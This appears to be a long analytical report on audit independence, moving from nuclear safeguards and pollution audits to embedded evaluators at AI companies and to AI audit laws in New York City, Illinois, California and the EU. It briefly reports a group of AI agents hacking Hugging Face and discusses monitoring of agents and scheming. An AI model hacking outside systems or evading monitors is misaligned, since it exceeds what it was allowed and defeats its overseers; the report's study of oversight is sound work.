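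Several governments, most prominently Russia, objected, particularly between 2012 and 2014. They argued that IAEA staff would make subjective and possibly political judgements about which countries to trust. They also worried about the use of intelligence from foreign governments, which an accused state might be unable to see or rebut. In 2014 the IAEA responded with a longer explanation of the concept. It listed the characteristics of a state that the agency would consider, such as its nuclear facilities and record of cooperation, and described them as objective. The published list makes the process easier to follow, but IAEA staff still have to decide which routes to a weapon are plausible.

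The critics have a good example from 2003. The United States and Britain had claimed that Iraq sought uranium from Africa, but the IAEA examined documents about a supposed deal with Niger and told the Security Council that they were not authentic. If the agency had simply added the governments' claims to an overall impression of Iraq, it would have reached a wrong conclusion that Iraq could hardly have disproved. Instead, it responded to the claims by examining the documents, and other experts could confirm what was wrong with them.

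The history of safeguards is much weaker evidence for expert judgement than a controlled experiment would be. After 1991 the inspectors in Iraq had both new legal powers over a defeated country and more freedom to follow suspicions, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. Nor does anybody know how many secret programmes the present approach has missed or deterred. The history is much stronger evidence of the fixed check's limits, because the inspectors carried out that check properly and it still could not have found what Iraq was hiding.

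### Conditions that favoured each approach

Fixed measurement did well when people already knew where to look and what to measure, as with a plant's chimney or a store of declared reactor fuel. Judgement did better when the main difficulty was deciding where to look. The Gujarat regulator had too few inspectors for the 20,000 plants it oversaw, and in Iraq the important buildings were missing from the declaration. The laboratory auditors had the relevant facts but had to decide which mattered most, and a form that treated every fact alike gave them little help.

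The other important condition was whether the auditor benefited from a clean finding. The auditors who did better without a checklist gained nothing by calling a company honest. In Gujarat, auditors who depended on the plants for work reported about two-thirds of the readings that were over the limit as compliant. A captured auditor can falsify a fixed test, and the test resists capture only to the extent that someone else is likely to repeat it. The earlier arithmetic on captured auditors therefore overstated the value of fixed tests, because it assumed that a client can corrupt only free judgement.

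None of the four experiments tested auditors who could use their own judgment and were paid by the company they were judging. The experiments therefore provide no measured counterpart to the 52% in that arithmetic, the share of captured auditors above which a reader should prefer the fixed test. Averaging their results wouldn't produce one, because a risk rating for an imaginary client, a dust reading and a visit to a textile plant have no common scale. The IAEA uses both approaches. Its inspectors still count declared material, and its analysts' suspicions affect where else the inspectors go.

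## Access against independence: evaluators embedded in AI companies

An embedded evaluator is well placed to decide where to look, but may benefit from reporting no problems. The AI company chooses its evaluators, decides what they may see and can decline to invite them back.

Two leading developers opened their offices on such terms in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave broad access to METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. In November, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations.

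### What an evaluator learns by being there

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. They planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They noticed gaps in the transcripts of the agents' actions, and received a more complete set only on the last visit. An auditor working from a fixed list of documents could have marked the transcripts as received on the first day without noticing the gaps.

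Outsiders can request only what they know or suspect exists. Suppose a log shows that a company's monitoring software raised no alarms one weekend. If an engineer mentions over lunch that the software had been switched off for repairs, the evaluator can ask for the repair records. The log alone would have given the evaluator no reason to ask. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says of employees, "They tell you what you're missing" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

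Conversations are also harder to stage than documents, as Wirecard's managers found when their trustee spoke without rehearsing. A remark over lunch is soft information, but it can lead to records that others can check, as the engineer's hunch about nervous developers can.

### How closeness threatens independence

Payment is the most familiar threat to independence, and the Gujarat experiment showed how badly it can distort an audit. Payment matters less for some AI evaluators. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the nonprofit accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers measure model usage. METR has other funding, and in August 2026 it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

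Evaluators who take no fee still need AI companies to give them access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by the findings, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

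The need for access can threaten evaluators' independence even if they care only about safety. They may soften a paragraph today so that they are still inside the company when something worse happens. That may even be the right decision, but readers of the paragraph can't tell that the evaluators made it.

Losing official relationships with developers would likely threaten the existence of an organisation built around embedded work, but an evaluator with other sources of information has less to lose. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, replying to a reader of his post on third-party risk assessment, wrote that losing these relationships would be a setback for Redwood but not a threat to its existence.

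A third threat is familiarity, which accounting researchers have studied by comparing auditors who have served a client for different lengths of time. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) found signs of poorer financial reporting in the first two or three years of an audit firm's relationship with a client, and no decline in relationships of nine years or more. New auditors probably miss things because they don't yet know the company. Carey and Simnett (2006) found that individual audit partners in Australia who had served a struggling client for a long time were less likely to warn that it might not survive. The two results are compatible, since a firm can keep its knowledge of a client while changing the partner in charge. Neither study assigned auditors to clients at random, and companies with troubled accounts may change auditors more often, so the evidence for either effect is only suggestive.

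Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) found that after US regulators closed local field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks elsewhere, which suggests that nearby supervisors had restrained them. But when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision after the 2008 crisis, his 2009 report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and employees who were afraid to speak up.

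The comparison also makes the AI arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them. Their findings are mostly confidential, but the regulator can act on them without telling the public. METR has no such power, so it depends much more on what it can publish. It also has fewer people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff.

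Even examiners' legal powers can shrink. Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025) cites industry executives who said that supervisors had begun to specify in advance what they would assess and to stick more closely to examination rulebooks. A regulator can therefore return from free judgement to fixed procedures without removing any examiners from banks.

Confidentiality duties can also prevent an evaluator from reporting findings, even when the evaluator's judgement is independent. But AI companies have real secrets, and evaluators can leak them by accident or on purpose. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Reuters reported that negotiators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working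 at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets, but employees are less likely to be candid when a colleague is watching. An evaluator tied to one company would also depend on it more and have no other company to compare it with.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that includes independent evaluation but does not specify how to conduct it.

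The companies were less generous at first in the negotiations. Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

OpenAI had already tried an embedded arrangement that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and their OpenAI-issued devices stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that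 OpenAI had the right to redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers could not tell how much, if anything, OpenAI had removed.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms.
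- In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge them in public.
- The third tier adds access like an employee's, with similar publication rights. METR was the only member when Anthropic announced the scheme.

Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News.

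OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. Besides METR, it chose Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models as they run. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of several of the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce details the terms of its own agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

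The table compares the arrangements. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model is rewarded for successful work.

| Evaluator | Access | Choice of questions | Payment | Publication and redaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops and office space; internal systems roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR decides | No fee | Anthropic has no veto; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
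| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training records and approved staff | Four claims agreed with OpenAI | – | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR decides, within that run | No fee | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
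| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected internal tests and transcripts | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | No fee; OpenAI pays for computing | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | – | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some published |

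At OpenAI, METR's evaluators work on a subject that OpenAI agreed to in advance. They can choose their searches and experiments within the largest training run, but they can't switch to a different run in the second week because it looks more worrying. At Anthropic they apparently could. In nuclear inspectors' terms, METR can go anywhere inside the declared site at OpenAI, while at Anthropic it has some chance of finding an undeclared site.

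Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models, so readers would learn nothing about that model from a clean public report. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is useful if the committee acts on them, but outsiders have to trust that it will.

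Goodfire's arrangement looks least like a third-party audit, because Goodfire's main readers are researchers at the company being audited. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such a sum shows some independence, but an evaluator still has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might make another offer.

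Apollo's earlier work raises the threat of self-review, because Apollo may now have to judge training that its own research helped to shape. Apollo Research reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it has already worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. That work also taught Apollo where such training tends to fail, so excluding evaluators with past ties would exclude much of the expertise.

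### What evaluators asked for, and what critics say they got

Evaluators had published their own terms before either company announced its arrangement. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, and the number later passed 200. The letter sets out five conditions:

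1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them share where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak freely to the company's board. Redaction is time-limited and protects only critical interests, such as security and privacy.
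4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on their funding even after reaching them.
5. Evaluators have the access of senior employees who do comparable risk work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to meeting the fifth condition, but it excludes model architecture, and the letter allows exceptions only for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. OpenAI meets much of the second condition by bringing in four organisations, but it does not meet the fifth condition. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

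The five conditions still let the company choose its evaluator, whereas the Gujarat reform assigned auditors at random. The letter's signatories include people from METR and Transluce, signing in a personal capacity, and organisations that companies already choose have less reason to propose random assignment. It would also have drawbacks, since few organisations could do this work and a company would have to show its most sensitive systems to one it didn't trust.

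Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators at OpenAI had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk only to employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

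Requesting interviews is a poor substitute for free access to staff when the evaluator doesn't know whom to ask for. A list of alignment experts would probably not include the employee who switched off the monitoring software. If the list is approved in advance, the company also knows which people to prepare, and so learns part of the test beforehand. But Von Arx's criticism applies most strongly to questions about the company's conduct. An evaluator who wants to know whether a checkpoint deceives its users can run experiments on it without reading anyone's messages.

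### When an employee's words need the company's signature

One of Apollo's terms covers soft information. Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose. Employees repeat rumours, misremember dates and describe how things worked before they changed teams, and an evaluator may misunderstand what they say. OpenAI would also find it much harder to disown a formal attestation it had signed than an engineer's casual comment.

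However, OpenAI decides which remarks to sign. Suppose one researcher tells Apollo that the team read every alert from a training run and found nothing alarming, and another says the team stopped reading alerts in the third week because there were too many. OpenAI would probably sign the first remark but might hesitate over the second, even if it was true. If it declined, and Apollo couldn't prove the second remark from the alert records, the report would include the reassuring remark in full and, at most, a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm another.

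Some invented figures show how informative that note is. Suppose again that one company in five has a serious problem. An employee at such a company mentions the problem 60% of the time. The evaluator can prove half of those reports independently, and the company refuses to attest to the rest. At companies without a problem, an employee raises a mistaken alarm 5% of the time, which the evaluator can't prove and the company won't attest to.

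| What happens | Serious problem | No serious problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The evaluator proves and publishes it | 30% | 0% |
| The company refuses to attest | 30% | 5% |
| No employee raises a problem | 40% | 95% |

If the evaluator had to keep refusals secret, the last two rows would look the same to the public. After a report with no bad news, the chance of a serious problem would be

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1) = 14.9%

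If the evaluator can disclose refusals, a report with neither bad news nor a refusal lowers the chance to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 9.5%

and a report that discloses a refusal raises it to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 60%

Readers still don't know what the employee said, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants the problem fixed, but the right to disclose a refusal restores much of the warning.

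A disclosed refusal is strong evidence of a problem only if refusals are rare when nothing is wrong. Suppose companies also decline to attest to something harmless in 40% of the cases where no employee raises a problem, perhaps because their lawyers dislike signing things. Refusals then occur at 46% of companies with a serious problem and 43% of those without, and a disclosed refusal raises the chance of a problem only from 20% to 21%. A company that wanted to make disclosed refusals less informative could refuse often. Apollo's right to explain how a refusal limits its conclusions helps, because readers can then take a refusal about alerts more seriously than one about office routines.

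An evaluator can handle conversations without giving the company this filter. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it interviewed key employees and used their answers as evidence. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced a conclusion, so that readers would know which parts they had to take on trust. Apollo's rule appears to restrict more than quotation, since a conclusion that rests on a conversation is also information based on that conversation.

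Asking for an attestation also reveals to OpenAI what an employee said. If only a few approved employees have discussed alerts with Apollo, their managers may be able to guess who said it. Employees who foresee this may keep the remark to themselves, and Apollo will then have no refusal to disclose.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, six weeks before the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack.

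Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him, only orally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied doing so. Wang warned that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

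OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator and called the matter a "significant breach of trust". The three wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

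Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI's statements don't describe what each person did and the researchers can't prove that they did nothing else. Employers sometimes dismiss people for real breaches and decline to discuss them, and sometimes invent breaches.

The dismissals may make the remaining staff less willing to talk to an embedded evaluator, whether or not they accept OpenAI's explanation. An employee who thinks the dismissals were a pretext will avoid evaluators. One who believes OpenAI will still wonder when helping METR becomes mishandling information, and the safest course is to say little. A list of approved employees could help in principle, because people on it could show that the company had allowed the conversation. Korbak's account suggests that this protection might be weak, since he had official approval to talk to METR and says he lost his job over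 how he did it.

The Forum's letter calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation, but its fourth condition does not mention the employees who talk to them. An evaluator who loses access can write about it, but an employee is likely to be more cautious, because losing the job could also mean losing shares or a visa.

### Producing facts and judging them

Embedded evaluators do several jobs, and independence matters more for some than for others. Shlegeris separates "fact generation", such as testing whether a model can help make a weapon, from "evidence analysis", such as reading a company's risk report and judging whether its conclusions follow.

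Shlegeris thinks the two jobs need quite different skills, and he finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* combines them in its proposed AI Assurance Levels. The security specialists who try to break into a company's network, for instance, don't need to work for the organisation making the overall assessment. He suspects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the facts needed to judge a company's risks, and that the company will report most of them.

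He also asks whether a report's conclusion rests on facts that the report doesn't state. He calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an accusation and expects to change the name. If an evaluator reports that a monitor missed 12 of 100 planted attacks, readers must trust the evaluator's honesty, but they can decide for themselves what the result implies. If the evaluator instead reports that the monitor is adequate, based on private information, readers must also trust the evaluator's judgement.

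An evaluator may withhold the company's information or its own. Shlegeris classifies METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as evidence analysis in which METR kept some of the company's information secret. In tests of dangerous capabilities, the evaluator usually withholds its own information, such as the questions. Redwood's review of some of OpenAI's training used only facts that readers could also see, so anyone who disagreed could redo the reasoning.

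A conclusion drawn from private evidence can be an embedded evaluator's most informative finding, because it can use everything the evaluator has learned. It is also the hardest to verify, so the evaluator's independence matters most. A timid evaluator can mislead readers far more by writing "we saw nothing of concern" than by reporting a stated test on a stated model. OpenAI heavily restricts the evidence Apollo can publish to support its conclusions, which pushes Apollo towards findings that require the most trust from readers. Readers also have less reason to trust those findings because OpenAI chooses the staff, scope and evidence.

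Evaluators can make private evidence somewhat easier to trust by describing what they had to leave out. On the title page of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. In a review of an Anthropic report, METR (2026) assessed the company's redactions by their scope and by whether METR agreed with the reasons given. Readers still have to believe METR, but its statements are specific enough that a later leak or lawsuit could prove them false.

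Evaluators can also hide which company a fact concerns. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers shared their most capable internal models and other non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose in the public report. Shlegeris notes that METR deliberately made it very hard to compare companies using the public report. In his view, comparison puts more pressure on a company to improve but gives it more to lose by sharing information. A policymaker who wants to know how risky the industry has become may accept this trade-off, but a customer choosing between two developers learns little from the report.

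An evaluator must also decide how to rate a company that withholds evidence. If it uses its best guess, a company that expects the evidence to lower its rating does better by disclosing nothing. If it assumes the worst, companies have a reason to disclose more, but they can dismiss a harsh rating as uninformed. Shlegeris cites AI Lab Watch, a project that at first gave Google a poor security mark because the company had disclosed little about its security. Some people at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said this made the ratings less credible.

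Apollo may soon face this choice. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported that Apollo considered its access too limited for a credible embedded assessment. It quoted Apollo's Alex Meinke, who said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. If so, Apollo can publish that it could not assess a claim and explain why. Readers would then have to judge whether OpenAI was protecting trade secrets or hiding bad news, using only the evidence Apollo is allowed to give.

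## Fixed tests and compliance reviews in AI audit rules

OpenAI could limit what Apollo saw because no law sets the terms of such an assessment. Several governments have begun to write audit rules for AI, and the rules differ in how much judgment they require from the auditor and therefore in what a clean report proves. New York City prescribes a calculation. Illinois will require auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and some researchers want auditors to judge the risk itself.

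### New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144 applies to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote in New York City. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is

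0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Anyone with the same data would calculate the same ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. US federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, yet an employer with a ratio of 0.4 can comply with Local Law 144 by publishing it, though other laws against discrimination still apply. A pass therefore proves only that an auditor calculated the ratio and the employer published it.

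The published ratio is also easy to misread when few people applied. If a tool selected 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the selection rates would be 40% and 30%, giving a ratio of 0.75. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.875.

For tools that give each candidate a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1, but if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men, no woman gets an interview.

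The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers. Suppose two firms use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. At one firm the tool selects 40 men and 20 women, and at the other it selects 20 men and 40 women. The pooled ratio is 1, indicating equal selection rates, although at each firm the tool selected one sex twice as often as the other.

The ratio doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. A program that chose candidates at random would usually score close to 1.

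In a 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is ignoring the law. An employer with a bad ratio has the most reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published ratios are probably better than the unpublished ones.

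A later review suggests that some of the missing audits were breaches. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office reported on the city department that enforces the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They could show how much the department had missed because the check was simple enough to repeat. But the department had relied mostly on complaints. It had received only two in two years, and rejected candidates seldom know enough about an employer's software to make one.

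### Illinois: did the company follow its own framework?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The yearly audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law otherwise largely follows those of California and New York.

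The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework describes the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above them, and the protection of unreleased models from theft. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

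The developer chooses the thresholds. Suppose it promises in its framework to test every new model on 20 simulated cyberattacks and to withhold any model that completes more than 10. A new model completes 9, and the developer releases it. The auditor can confirm from the logs that the test took place, that the count was right and that the developer kept its promise. The Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether 10 is a safe limit, or whether the model would have completed 12 if the testers had tried for another week. The developer could later raise the limit to 15, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

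How much a clean report is worth therefore depends on the reader's question. Suppose that one developer in five breaks its own framework, and that the audit catches 70% of those and wrongly accuses 5% of the rest. After a clean report, the chance that the developer is breaking its framework is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 7.3%

Suppose also that one developer in five has an unsafe model, and that 30% of those developers break their frameworks, compared with 17.5% of the others. The same clean report then lowers the chance of an unsafe model from 20% to only 18.4%. These figures are invented, and the drop would be larger if developers with unsafe models broke their frameworks more often. But readers can learn about safety from the audit only to the extent that keeping the framework is correlated with having a safe model.

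Developers could make audits easier to pass by promising less in their published frameworks. An auditor can check whether a company ran 20 tests it named, but has little basis for failing a company that promised only "appropriate testing." Public scrutiny limits this somewhat, because critics can point out when a framework is vague or weaker than the previous version. The audit makes it harder for a company to publish an impressive framework and ignore it.

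The Act's independence rules fall short of the reforms that researchers introduced to pollution audits in Gujarat. The Act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the Gujarat plants did before the reforms, and the audit provisions include nothing like the surprise backchecks used in Gujarat.

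Checking the auditor's work could also be difficult. Auditors can see whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can make them read sensitive papers on its premises and stop them from copying, keeping or taking notes on what they read. Another experienced auditor who later reviewed the audit file might therefore be unable to tell what evidence supported the conclusion. The developer publishes the report with redactions, which it must describe and justify, and can also redact the copy that state officials request.

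The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have but AI evaluators mostly lack. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a letter in which several business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it had no comprehensive standard procedures. An Illinois auditor will probably have to use accountants' general assurance standards and decide alone what counts as enough evidence about an AI model.

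### California: who counts as an auditor?

California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring audits. A draft of its 2025 law on frontier models would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the law. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI and on what terms.

SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, which leaves room for professional judgement. Developers don't have to hire these auditors, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

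The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show lawmakers losing confidence in what a pass would prove. At first, the bill would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over harm the models caused. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the person suing could rebut. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

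The drafters also changed what the audit covers. One draft defined it as an assessment of whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version covers the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can assess these more easily and support their conclusions with documents, but a company with good controls could still have a dangerous model.

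The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or conduct one of these audits without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove auditors from the register. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the auditee during an audit, or take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An earlier draft banned them from working for the auditee for 12 months before and after the audit. That ban would have been easy to check from an employment record, but regulators and auditors can disagree about what would reasonably impair objectivity.

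NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture would provide it with embedded evaluators, while another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses. A regulator could see this as an obvious conflict of interest, or accept that separate teams do the two jobs.

According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate AI audit. The two laws don't settle either question.

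### The EU: outsiders test the model

NPR describes outside evaluation under the EU's AI Act as recommended, not required. The details are in a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models.

Developers that sign this chapter write a safety framework and assess for themselves at least once a year whether they are following it. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A developer can skip the outside tests only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator.

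Under the Illinois rules, outsiders therefore check whether the company keeps its promises, while under the EU code they test what the model can do. In the example of the 20 simulated cyberattacks, an EU evaluator might discover that the model completes 12 when skilled people spend longer on it. But the evaluator might not learn that the company had skipped the same test on a model it uses only internally, which an Illinois auditor could find in the records. Neither set of rules requires an outsider to combine such findings and judge how dangerous the company's activities are.

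The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June 2026, goes further in that direction. According to the committee's analysis of SB 813, licensed organisations would check twice a year whether a large developer complied with the Act and whether its framework was adequate. An auditor under those rules could object that a limit of 10 out of 20 was too high.

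### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company, because an audit can be right about one system and still mislead readers about the company's risks. Auditors may examine the flagship product while the company uses a riskier model internally. The company may loosen a filter a week after the audit. Combining parts that are each safe can create new dangers. Readers also can't infer much from a well-protected public service about how well the company guards the model behind it. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can easily examine what is easiest to read instead of what matters most for risk.

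Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would show readers how far an audit has ruled out such errors. They are loosely modelled on the limited and reasonable assurance that accountants provide. The cost estimates come from the same proposal, which describes them as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What readers must still take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, through the interface that software developers use; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says about itself |
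| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of key systems; training and test logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | That the parts the auditor sampled resemble the rest, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
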